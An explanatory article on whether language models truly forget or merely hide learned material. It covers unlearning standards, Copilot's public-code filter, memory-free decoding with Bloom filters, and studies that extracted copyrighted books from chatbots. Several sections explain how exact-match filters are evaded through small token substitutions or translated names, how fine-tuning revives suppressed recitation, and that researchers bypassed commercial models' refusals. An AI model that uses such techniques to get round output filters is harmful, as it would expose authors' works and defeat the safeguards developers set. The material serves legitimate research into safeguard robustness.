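# Hiding what a language model has learned: output filters, alignment tuning and removal from the weights

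## What it means to hide knowledge instead of removing it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of documents, and in the process it picks up much of what they contain, such as facts, passages of books, people's personal details and instructions for dangerous work. Developers often have reason to keep some of this from users. They can try to hide it, by blocking or discouraging answers that would reveal it, or try to remove it, so that the model is as it would have been if it had never been trained on that material. The two are easy to confuse because a user whose question goes unanswered sees the same thing in both cases.

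### How a model holds what it has learned

The program is a neural network, which passes data through layers of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). After training, the weights determine what the model computes, and the training documents are no longer part of the model.

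A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when it learns to predict text of every kind. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Alignment tuning is fine-tuning meant to shape how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses.

An administrator can remove an address from a database by deleting its row, but a language model doesn't store facts in separate records. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge as spread over many weights and entangled there, so a change aimed at one fact can damage others that share the same weights. A single fact can also appear in many places and forms in the training data. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) gives the example of "Biden is the US president", a statement that turned up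 in news articles, books and casual messages, and that countless other sentences imply. Training blends all of these into the same weights. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), researchers typically cannot identify where or how a model stores any particular item.

Some of what a model learns does stay close to the original text. Verbatim memorisation is storage of a training passage such that the model can reproduce it word for word, or nearly so. General knowledge is what the model has drawn from many passages at once, and it can express that knowledge in sentences that no document contained. One way of separating the two is to ask what a single training example changed. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use a score that Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2020. For an example *i* in a training set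 *D*:

memorisation of *i* = Pr[a model trained on *D* gets *i* right] − Pr[a model trained on *D* without *i* gets *i* right]

A photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair" scores high because no model would produce that label without having seen that example, while a fact repeated in a thousand other documents scores close to zero.

Researchers cannot retrain a large model for every sentence, so those who study text look at probabilities instead. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares how readily a model produces passages from its training data with how readily it produces similar passages that were not in that data. The second figure measures how predictable the text is, and only the excess over it is evidence of memorisation. This correction matters for short passages. OLMo 2 32B, an open model, completed the next ten tokens (words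 or parts of words) of Wikipedia passages outside its training data about 24 per cent as often as it did for passages it had trained on.

For 50-token passages from books, the threshold for calling a passage memorised by Llama 3.1 70B was as low as a probability of 10⁻²⁷. That is an average of about 0.29 per token, far better than chance for fifty tokens in a row, yet no one would ever see the passage by prompting the model repeatedly. A passage can therefore remain in the weights without appearing in any answer, so its absence from the answers is poor evidence that it has been removed.

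Memorisation of this kind has limits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight, or roughly 675 megabytes for their largest model, which had 1.5 billion weights. They found that models memorise until this capacity is full and then begin to generalise. Most of what makes a model useful is general knowledge, which is harder to remove because it has no single source.

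### Where a developer can act

Before pretraining, a developer can keep knowledge out of a model by leaving documents out of the data. This is called data filtering, and it requires the developer to decide in advance what is unwanted and then find it. After training, the developer can try to erase specific knowledge by altering the weights, which researchers call machine unlearning. One simple method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training signal on the unwanted text, so that each step makes the text less probable.

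Alignment tuning also changes the weights, but the developer trains the model on examples of refusal without trying to erase the underlying knowledge. The remaining option is to leave the weights unchanged and put other software around the model. An output filter checks the model's text and blocks or changes some of it. Some filters look for exact wording, while others, called classifier guards, are trained models that judge meaning. Similar filters can screen what the user types. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers increasingly layer safeguards from several stages to limit the damage when one fails.

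Many methods meant to remove knowledge from a language model may in practice only restrict its output, according to *SoK*, a survey of machine unlearning (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025). The survey sorts methods by what their inventors intended. It lists gradient ascent among those meant to remove knowledge, and training a model to answer "I don't know" among those meant only to restrict output.

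### Removal and suppression

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal, which takes the effect of chosen training data out of the trained model, from suppression, which keeps chosen content out of the model's outputs. The paper counts both output filters and fine-tuning that steers a model away from a subject as suppression. Although fine-tuning changes the weights, neither method guarantees anything about what the weights still encode.

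They mainly argue that neither removing information from a model nor suppressing it in the output guarantees the other. It is easier to see why suppression doesn't guarantee removal. Information left in the weights can still influence what the model produces, and an unusual prompt may bring it out.

Removing material from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model can't produce something similar. Suppose a developer deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from an image generator's training data and retrains it from scratch. The remaining data may include photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween, and the new model may combine what it learned from these into something very like the character. The developer could also delete comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form, but the model would then lose a great deal that nobody wanted to remove.

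Observed information is what the training data literally contain, and latent information is what a model can derive from them. If one document places a party at Susan's house and another places Susan in Philadelphia, a model may be able to work out where the guests will be. Deleting a document removes the information it contains, but not what the model can infer from the others. The same is true of dangerous subjects. A school chemistry course is harmless and useful, but one can derive the formulas of some toxic molecules from the course as a whole.

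This half of the argument has at least one real case behind it. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can produce recognisable images of Mickey Mouse, apparently because the data included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. Another of the group's examples, a deleted phone number that the model might still generate, seems weaker, because a model that has learned only what phone numbers look like can do little better than guess at any particular one. The argument applies best to concepts that leave traces throughout the data, and much less to an isolated string of digits.

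Information can also return from outside the weights. A user can paste the missing material into the conversation, and the model can then reason about it as though it had never been removed. Many products now also connect a model to search, stored memory or other tools. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tests of the model alone cannot establish that information has been removed from such a system.

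Suppression can still be a reasonable substitute for removal in some cases. It costs far less than retraining, and it can suppress latent information, which deletion from the training data cannot reliably do. Bogen and colleagues themselves suspect that in many cases the interested parties care mainly about the output. However, a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to be able to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole keeps the knowledge even if the generator has lost it.

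### The retrained reference model

To judge whether a method has removed something, one needs to know what success would look like. The usual standard is a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state it formally. Let *D* be the training data and *F* the forget set, the part whose influence is to go. What is left, *D* without *F*, is the retain set. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the same data give slightly different weights on each run. The comparison is therefore between two probability distributions over models. Write *A* for the model that an unlearning method returns and *B* for one trained on the retain set alone. Unlearning is exact if *A* and *B* have the same distribution. It is approximate if the distributions are close, and one common definition of close requires, for every set *S* of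 possible outcomes,

Pr[*A* ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*B* ∈ *S*] + δ

and the same with *A* and *B* exchanged. The numbers ε and δ set the tolerance; with both at zero the distributions are identical. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, a feature that half of all retrained models show could appear in at most about 55 per cent of the treated ones. The comparison may concern the weights themselves or only the behaviour of the two models.

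A model can fail to answer questions about the forget set without meeting this standard. A retrained model may still give partly correct answers, because it learned related things elsewhere, and a model that refuses every such question then visibly differs from it. The standard also covers general skills learned from the data. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on mathematical reasoning that its developer had no right to use. If the treated model fails the questions in that set but keeps a general skill it gained from them, and a retrained model would lack that skill, the data still influences the treated model.

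Researchers disagree about whether this is the right target and about what "machine unlearning" should mean. Yoon and colleagues would use the term only for closeness to the retrained model. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept when the forget set holds only samples of it. Their reference is therefore a model trained without any example of the concept. The two reference models may be the same for a private letter, but they differ greatly for a subject like weapons chemistry, because a developer can collect only some of the relevant texts.

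Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a narrower test for single facts, which is whether the weights would be predictably different if the fact were different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the weights after unlearning would be the same, apart from chance, in a world where it was founded in 1949, they hold no information about the year.

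Retraining would satisfy the standard by definition, but developers rarely do it because it is so expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Taken literally, a single deletion request would require repeating the entire training run. Developers must also find the forget set. In Liu's example, forgetting Harry Potter would mean finding every reference to it in a trillion tokens. Liu suggests that developers collect deletion requests and satisfy them together when they next train a new model, as many do periodically anyway.

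Methods that use less compute than retraining start from the finished model and try to approximate the retrained reference model. They face a theoretical difficulty as well as practical ones. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves, for a simple linear model trained in two stages, that gradient ascent makes two models diverge if they were trained on the same data in different orders. After enough steps, they cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

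### Levels of access

Whether a safeguard holds depends on what access the person trying to get past it has to the model. Most people exchange text with a model through a chat window. The model is hosted, meaning that its weights stay on the developer's computers and every message can pass through the developer's filters. With this level of access, a refusal or a filter may be enough to stop ordinary questions, though someone who systematically tries different wordings may still find one that works.

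Some developers also sell fine-tuning, in which they train a private copy of the model on examples the customer supplies, without handing over the weights. The developer can inspect the examples and keep filters around the copy. But training on the customer's examples changes the weights and can weaken the effects of alignment tuning. The copy may then answer requests that the original model refused in chat, while an output filter may still block those answers.

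Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without the filter used in the developer's service, and alter its weights. The developer cannot recall the model after release. Alignment tuning is part of the downloaded weights, but users can remove it with further training. Shankar and colleagues conclude that only true forgetting, which makes a model equivalent to a retrained one, offers any robustness against someone with this much access.

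### The idea of a relearning test

A model that has stopped giving certain answers may still hold the knowledge behind them. A relearning test checks for this by fine-tuning the treated model a little and observing how the missing knowledge returns. If the treatment left the facts in the weights but made them inaccessible, a small amount of training may bring many of them back together, whereas a model that has lost them must learn each one again. The test needs a baseline, because any model can learn what someone teaches it. Deeb and Roger therefore divide the facts into two groups that carry no information about each other, such as the years of unrelated events. They treat the model to forget both groups, retrain it on one, and ask about the other. Good answers about the second group suggest that the knowledge was never removed, since knowing the year of one event doesn't help the model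 guess the year of another. A poor score is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because different or longer training might have recovered it. The reasoning also fails if the retraining itself supplies the answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) finds this danger even in fine-tuning on the retain set alone.

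## Blocking exact matches: GitHub Copilot's filter and memory-free decoding

The simplest output filter compares a model's text with a stored collection of documents and blocks any long passage that also appears there. GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant that suggests code to programmers as they type, has a well-known filter of this kind. The models behind Copilot learned partly from public code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Much of that code carries licences with conditions on copying, so a programmer who accepts a suggestion that repeats it may unknowingly take on obligations.

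### Copilot's filter for public code

GitHub added the filter in June 2022. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), it blocked suggestions of 150 characters or more that matched public code, ignoring whitespace. The current version compares each suggestion, together with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against the public code on GitHub, and withholds the suggestion if it finds a match or near match. In *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, GitHub vice-president Ryan Salva explains that the software removes whitespace before comparing, and that after a match it discards the suggestion and takes the next one in the queue. Passwords and email addresses are far too short for this comparison to catch, but Copilot has a separate check that cuts off or discards a response containing one.

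The filter searches an index of all public repositories (project folders) on GitHub, refreshed every few months, rather than the model's training data. It can therefore miss a passage that the model learned elsewhere, and it can block code that the model would have written even if it had never seen the matching file. GitHub gives the example of FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise with an obvious solution. Copilot's suggestion for it will typically match public code somewhere, so the match is poor evidence of memorisation.

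According to GitHub, less than one per cent of suggestions are matches. Salva says they are far more common when a programmer has just started a new file or project and the model has little other code to work from. If users switch the filter off, Copilot shows the matching suggestion with a link to the original and its licence, if it finds one.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, describes the filter as an additional layer of protection and repeats the assurance that Copilot's models "do not contain any code". This is true in the sense that the weights hold no source files, but it is misleading if it suggests that the models can't memorise code and reproduce it verbatim.

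### Memory-free decoding

GitHub had not published how its filter worked, so Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a stricter one for *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). They tested it on GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte collection.

A filter that checks finished text can only reject it and ask the model to try again. If the model is nearly certain of a memorised passage, it will produce the same passage on every attempt and the user will get nothing. Ippolito and colleagues' method, memory-free decoding, intervenes while the model is writing. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Before the model picks one, the software joins each candidate to the tokens just before it and checks whether the result is an n-gram (a sequence of n consecutive tokens) from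 the training data. The team set n at 10. If *p* is the text so far, *t* a candidate token and *D* the set of stored 10-grams, the rule is

Pr(*t* | *p*) = 0 whenever the last nine tokens of *p*, followed by *t*, form a member of *D*.

The model then chooses among the remaining tokens. It never has to start again, and its output can't contain any ten-token sequence in *D*.

A small n would block ordinary phrases, while a large n would let through longer copied passages. Even with n set to 10, the filter blocks "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog."

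### Making the lookup cheap with a Bloom filter

The software has to make this check continually, and searching hundreds of gigabytes of text each time would be far too slow. A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom devised in 1970, avoids the search by storing a pattern of bits instead of the text.

A Bloom filter starts as a row of *m* bits, all 0. It uses *k* hash functions, each of which turns a piece of text into a position in the row. The positions look random, but the same text always gives the same ones. To add an n-gram, the software computes its *k* positions and sets those bits to 1. To look one up, it computes the positions again and reads the bits. If any of them is 0, the n-gram is definitely not in the collection. If all are 1, it probably is, although other n-grams may have set the same bits.

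The rate of these false positives follows from the size of the row. Adding *N* items means setting a bit *kN* times. The chance that all of these miss a particular bit is (1 − 1/*m*)^(*kN*), which is very close to e^(−*kN*/*m*). A false positive needs *k* bits that are all 1, so

false-positive rate ≈ (1 − e^(−*kN*/*m*))^*k*.

With 10 bits per item and 7 hash functions, *kN*/*m* is 0.7, and e^(−0.7) is about 0.497. The chance that a given bit is 1 is therefore about 0.503, and the false-positive rate is 0.503⁷, or about 0.8 per cent. If the number of items doubles and the row of bits stays the same length, the rate rises to about 14 per cent.

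Ippolito and colleagues also used 7 hash functions and accepted a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent. To save space, they stored only 10-grams that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, because models mostly memorise text they have seen repeatedly. The filter was 1.6 gigabytes, and a single processor core could make 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds.

Without the filter, the GPT-Neo model with 6 billion weights was prompted with passages from its training data and continued more than 12,000 of them exactly. With the filter, it continued only four exactly, all of which were missing from the filter because they occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile.

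### Near-copies

The team built this filter to find out what would still get past it. They counted a continuation as a near-copy if its BLEU score against the original was above 0.75. BLEU runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many short word sequences two texts share. They chose the 0.75 threshold by reading examples and warned that it could overcount or undercount near-copies.

Counting near-copies as well as exact copies as much as doubled the number of memorised passages found in GPT-Neo's unfiltered output. A filter for exact matches would have let all of these near-copies through. Memory-free decoding made the output less like the original, but the average similarity score stayed at around 0.6 for every model size. Changing fewer than five tokens was enough to get most 50-token continuations past the filter.

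Suppose the model has written nine tokens of a memorised passage and the filter blocks the tenth because it would complete a forbidden 10-gram. The model writes something else, perhaps "&" for "and", and then returns to the passage. Each of the next nine 10-grams contains the substituted token, so none of them matches the filter. The filter doesn't block another token until ten tokens later, so a text can agree with its source in nine tokens out of ten and still contain no forbidden sequence.

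The same study tested the 2022 version of Copilot with the filter on. Given the start of a famous function from the video game *Quake*, Copilot correctly stopped before completing it. When the variable names in the opening were in French, Copilot completed the function with French names throughout, and the filter did not block it. This could happen to a French programmer who wasn't trying to evade the filter. Copilot's output also sometimes passed the filter when the prompt was simply a passage common in public data, because Copilot introduced small errors or changed capital letters as it copied. This second result seems more important for a product like Copilot, since people who switch the filter on usually want it to work.

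Later models show the same gap. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) counted a passage as extractable if a model, given its opening, would produce the rest at least once in a thousand attempts. With OLMo 2 32B, 1.42 per cent of Wikipedia passages were extractable word for word, and 2.57 per cent were extractable when small differences were allowed. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an older model, Llama 1 13B, had about a 14 per cent chance of producing the exact continuation and about a 21 per cent chance of producing one of two near-copies. A filter that blocked only the exact text would have let both near-copies through.

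Adding the variants to the filter isn't practical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ from it in at most two places. Nearly all are nonsense, but nobody can list in advance the ones that a model might write. A filter can easily ignore capitals, punctuation and spacing, but a Bloom filter can't detect other near matches, because its hash functions send two sentences that differ by one word to unrelated positions. A thorough paraphrase may share no long sequence with its source, and a translation shares almost none, yet the model can produce either from what is stored in its weights. Catching paraphrases and translations requires a filter based on meaning, such as a classifier guard.

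### The case for exact matching

Whether a paraphrase is a failure depends on what the filter is for. If the aim is to keep someone's medical history private, a paraphrase still reveals it. But US copyright law generally protects only the expression in a text, not the facts. In *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue on this ground that making a model forget a copyrighted work altogether goes further than necessary. A filter can block long quotations and leave the model able to use the facts.

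Their own method, BloomScrub, checks a finished answer against a Bloom filter of 25-character sequences and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations. If any quotation exceeds a set limit, a second model is shown those passages and rewrites the answer. Both steps repeat until no quotation is over the limit. If that doesn't happen within a fixed number of rounds, the system can refuse to answer, which guarantees that no quotation over the limit reaches the user. The guarantee covers only exact wording, and the method is in effect designed to turn copies into paraphrases.

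Zhang and colleagues compared it with memory-free decoding on two collections of news articles. They gave the model the start of each article and measured the longest match between its continuation and the real one. They also asked the model factual questions to see how much the filtering worsened its answers.

| Method | NewsSpan: longest match (characters) | NewsSpan: factual score | NewsQA: longest match (characters) | NewsQA: factual score |
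|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 542 | 47.9% | 314 | 27.7% |
| Memory-free decoding | 73 | 45.0% | 164 | 25.8% |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 47.8% | 50 | 27.7% |

Both methods removed the longest quotations. Factual knowledge scores fell by only two or three points with memory-free decoding and by almost nothing with BloomScrub. Neither method changes the weights, so any drop comes from changes to the wording.

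That loss can be larger in fields with fixed phrases. Ippolito and colleagues checked the reference answers of standard benchmarks against their filter and found a forbidden 10-gram in 88.6 per cent of the summaries of US bills. Many bills have to name laws such as the "Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974", which cannot be reworded. The figure is a worst case, since a summary can be good without matching the reference word for word. They suggested leaving legal documents and other acceptable sources out of the filter, or using a longer n-gram.

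An exact-match filter is also quick to update. A novel of 150,000 tokens contains about that many 10-grams, and adding one to a Bloom filter takes roughly as much work as looking one up. At the speed Ippolito and colleagues measured, adding the book would take about a second and require no retraining. Removing a book is harder. Other texts may share its bits, so the operator of a basic Bloom filter has to rebuild the row from the remaining documents. These advantages hold only for hosted models.

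### What providers use now

Google has a comparable safeguard in its service for developers using Gemini models. When it is triggered, the model stops writing and the service returns the reason "RECITATION". In its *Troubleshooting guide*, Google says only that the output "may resemble certain data" and doesn't specify how long or close a match must be. Elsewhere in its developer documentation, Google describes recited passages as copyrighted material from the model's training data.

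For code, providers often cite the source of a match and let the user decide whether to use it. Google Cloud gives a citation, sometimes with the licence, when its Gemini products quote existing code at length. GitHub has moved towards this approach with its agents, which carry out whole programming tasks on their own. In *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), GitHub announced that the agent marks matching code in its log and links to the original. It does this even for customers who have set Copilot to block matches, because the agent doesn't support blocking.

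GitHub's *Application card* for these products also warns that Copilot's command-line tool and Spark, which builds complete applications from a description, may produce code that matches public code even when the setting is "Block". Spark doesn't link to the original either, so its users have to find any copied code themselves.

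## Copyrighted books inside aligned chatbots

Developers also use alignment tuning to stop chatbots from reciting copyrighted books. An aligned chatbot will usually discuss a novel or imitate its style but decline to reproduce a chapter. In early 2026, two groups of researchers published tests of how much text from copyrighted books such chatbots still contain.

An earlier study, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), tested 200 books on 14 base models, which have gone through pretraining but no alignment tuning and simply continue whatever text they receive. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books completely. Starting from only the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the researchers could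 make it produce almost the entire book, with the same result every time. These results show that weights can hold whole books, but they don't show how much of that text an aligned chatbot would output.

### Fine-tuning on some books and testing on others

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, three aligned chatbots that refuse direct requests for long passages from copyrighted books. They trained each model to expand a summary of a scene into the full scene, a task that a commercial writing assistant might well perform, with the author's own text as the correct answer. They then gave each model summaries from books they had kept out of the fine-tuning, to see whether it would write new prose or reproduce the original.

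The researchers never held the weights of GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sell to customers.

The test set was 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors, ranging from Nobel laureates to E. L. James, who wrote *Fifty Shades of Grey*. The team cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o write a detailed summary of each, about half as long as the excerpt and with the events in their original order. Each model made 100 attempts at every excerpt, for a total of more than seven million.

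For 30 of the books, the team fine-tuned the models on other works by the same author. For the remaining 51, by 32 other authors, they fine-tuned the models only on books by the Japanese novelist Haruki Murakami.

### How the coverage score works

An attempt might contain a sentence from the book here and half a sentence there. To add these up, Liu and colleagues defined a score called book memorization coverage, or bmc@k. It is the share of a book's words that lie inside at least one matching run of *k* words or more:

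bmc@k = words of the book inside a match of at least *k* words ÷ all words of the book

They set *k* at 5 and give the result as a percentage. The software compares each attempt with the whole book, including the parts the summary doesn't describe. It then removes any stretch of five or more words that also appears in the summary, because the model could have copied it from there. The rest of a match counts only if it is still at least *k* words long.

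Suppose that an entire book consists of this invented sentence of 20 words:

> The lighthouse keeper climbed the stairs every evening and lit the lamp before the first boats came home from sea.

One attempt contains "keeper climbed the stairs every evening and", which matches words 3 to 9. Another contains "lit the lamp before the first", which matches words 10 to 15. A third contains only "boats came home", which is too short to count. Together the matches cover 13 of the 20 words, so the score is 65 per cent.

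Suppose the summary happened to include the phrase "lit the lamp before the". The software removes those five words, and the remaining word, "first", is too short to keep. The score drops to 7 out of 20, or 35 per cent.

Without that phrase in the summary, the two matches would have formed an unbroken block of 13 words, although no attempt produced more than seven in a row. The study therefore reports both the longest block pieced together from all attempts and the longest match within a single attempt. For *The Hunger Games*, GPT-4o's longest block was 3,761 words, but its longest single match was 467. The single match is a better guide to what one person might see.

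### What came out

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 7.36 per cent on average across the 81 books, and its longest match in any attempt was 26 words. Because of the cost, the team ran this baseline in full only on GPT-4o, but a preliminary check suggested that the other two models behaved the same way. Given the summaries, GPT-4o wrote new prose that followed the plot rather than refusing, and it did so across 100 attempts at every excerpt. Alignment tuning therefore worked as a developer would want for customers who use the model without fine-tuning it.

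After fine-tuning on other books by the same author, the three models averaged about 35 per cent. GPT-4o reached 61 per cent of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go*, and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced 406 consecutive words from a collection of Joan Didion's essays.

The models trained only on Murakami averaged 48.5 per cent on books by unrelated authors. This can't be compared directly with the average for models trained on an author's own writing, because the Murakami models were tested on different books, including many more bestsellers. To check whether Murakami was a special case, the team repeated the experiment with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors. Each test book scored almost the same as before, with a correlation of 0.98. The amount of text the models reproduced depended on the test book and hardly at all on the training author.

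GPT-4o's results for seven of the books, after training on Murakami alone, show how wide the range was.

| Book | Score before | Score after | Longest single match before (words) | Longest single match after (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 11 | 394 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 15 | 467 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 18 | 425 |
| *Beach Read* | 7.2% | 38.0% | 13 | 17 |
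| *Gone Girl* | 6.2% | 35.0% | 17 | 95 |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 13 | 15 |
| *Portnoy's Complaint* | 4.0% | 20.1% | 15 | 20 |

The study's headline figure of 85 to 90 per cent applies only to its top few results, such as those for *Coraline*, *Twilight* and *Sapiens*. At the low end, GPT-4o never produced more than 15 consecutive words of *Human Acts*, even though the book's score quadrupled.

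That is possible because the score counts very short matches. In the tests with unrelated authors, 77 per cent of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and under 6 per cent were in matches of 50 words or more. Two novels can easily share a phrase of five ordinary words, and 100 attempts at every excerpt give the model many chances to produce one.

To measure this effect, Liu and colleagues compared 30 of the books with what the fine-tuned models wrote when given summaries of different books. The average score was 11.1 per cent, higher than the aligned GPT-4o scored on the right books. A score of 20 per cent for *Portnoy's Complaint* is therefore less than twice what chance would give, although it is five times GPT-4o's score before fine-tuning. The true chance level is probably somewhat higher, because an attempt at the right scene will share names and events with the original.

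The paper argues that the coverage does not come from short generic matches. This is clearly true of *Coraline*, where matches of 50 words or more alone cover 69 per cent of the book, but much less clear for a typical book in the sample. Long single matches are better evidence than the average score, because memorisation is the only plausible explanation for 400 identical words in a row.

The books are also atypical because they are by established authors. Books with more ratings on the website Goodreads tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.70), so an obscure novel would probably yield much less.

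### Why the controls matter

The fine-tuning examples contained no text from the test books, so the models must have learned the long passages earlier. It is still unclear what the fine-tuning did. Learning to turn a summary into a scene may have been enough, or the fine-tuning text may have had to be of a certain kind.

To find out, the team fine-tuned the models on the same task using either public-domain novels by Virginia Woolf or 5,736 machine-written short stories attributed to an invented author. They then tested the resulting models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Woolf's novels worked about as well as Murakami's, while the synthetic stories raised the score only slightly and produced almost no long passages.

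If learning the task had been enough, the synthetic stories should have worked too. Liu and colleagues conclude that what matters is overlap with the pretraining data, which almost certainly included Woolf's novels but not the synthetic stories. In their explanation, training on familiar text restores the model's access to other things it stored during pretraining.

This seems plausible, but the evidence comes from only one test book. Woolf's prose also differs from simple machine-written stories in ways that have nothing to do with pretraining. A fairer comparison would use human-written novels published after the models' pretraining data ended. In either case, the models had already stored the text, and the only doubt is about what it takes to extract it.

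The Woolf result means that a company selling fine-tuning can't rely on checking its customers' examples for copyrighted text, because a set of public-domain novels would pass the check.

Summaries that revealed more of an excerpt's wording did not lead to noticeably more copying. The team measured the overlap between each summary and its excerpt in four ways and compared it with the longest match that the model produced. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the correlations were all close to zero. This weakens another possible objection, that the summaries gave the text away because they were long and followed the original closely.

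### The same model before and after alignment

Only OpenAI and Google can examine GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro as they were before alignment tuning. Meta, however, published both the base model of Llama 3.1 405B and an instruction-tuned version, which it had trained further to follow requests and behave as a chatbot. Liu and colleagues could therefore test both versions on the same books and then fine-tune the chatbot version on Murakami.

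The base model scored up to 92 per cent, with passages of up to 2,680 words. In the instruction-tuned model, the scores fell to between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent, close to chance. After fine-tuning on Murakami, they rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. Scores for two French novels followed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning text was all in English.

The books' text was in the base model, almost disappeared from the chatbot's answers, and returned after training on different books. This is the study's most direct evidence that alignment tuning hid the books rather than removing them. Deeb and Roger's relearning test for facts relies on the same reasoning.

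The recovery was incomplete, and the scores are not enough to tell why. Alignment tuning may have damaged some of the stored text, or the fine-tuning may have failed to recover text that was still intact. It is also unclear how much of the original fall in recitation was deliberate. Instruction tuning trains a model to answer requests rather than continue text, so it would probably reduce recitation even if nobody had trained the model to respect copyright.

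### How the models retrieve the text

The fine-tuned models often responded to a summary with real text from a different part of the same book. Such text made up about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 21 per cent of Gemini's and 14 per cent of DeepSeek's. The passage was usually related to the one summarised. It was 4.4 times as likely as a random passage to be in the tenth of the book most similar to the prompt. For Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different summaries led to the same excerpt.

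Liu and colleagues infer that the models store passages in a network of associations, so that a theme or an author's name can lead a model to reproduce the exact words. A person who fine-tunes a model to write in an author's style may therefore publish that author's sentences without knowing it.

The fine-tuned copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro still ran behind Google's output filter and often returned an empty response with the "RECITATION" notice, this time naming the book. The filter probably explains part of the gap between the models on *The Hunger Games*, where Gemini's longest single match was 76 words and GPT-4o's was 467. But the filter was not reliable. *Sapiens* also triggered it, yet Gemini produced 445 consecutive words of the book in one attempt and covered 85 per cent of it overall.

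All three models tended to reproduce the same parts of the same books, with correlations of at least 0.90 between their scores, which suggests that their developers used much the same sources. To see whether the memorised passages could have come from web pages, the team searched for them in two large collections of web text. When the search ignored punctuation and capitals, only about 13 per cent of the passages longer than 150 words were missing. About 90 per cent had no exact match, but a curly quotation mark in place of a straight one was enough to prevent a match.

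Web copies could therefore explain more of the memorisation than the exact search implies. The models may well have learned from whole books too, since 80 of the 81 books appear in Books3 or Library Genesis, two well-known pirated collections. A developer filtering training data to keep a novel out of a model would have to find the excerpts people have posted online as well as the book itself.

### Chatbots as their makers serve them

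In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models without changing their weights: Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Grok 3 from xAI. They gave each model a short opening from a book and compared its entire continuation with the original. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team bypassed their safeguards. Gemini and Grok complied with the initial request, although Google's filter interrupted some early Gemini runs until the team bypassed it too.

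Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is much stricter than bmc@5. It counts only passages with at least 100 matching words in the same order as in the book. Small gaps between the matching pieces are allowed, but the words in them don't count. They chose this measure to avoid mistaking chance matches for memorisation, and accepted that it would miss some copying. Their detailed results include the following.

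| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 3.9% |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The *Harry Potter* figures are slightly higher in the paper's summary, at 95.8 per cent for Claude. Claude also produced nearly all of *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are in the public domain in the United States.

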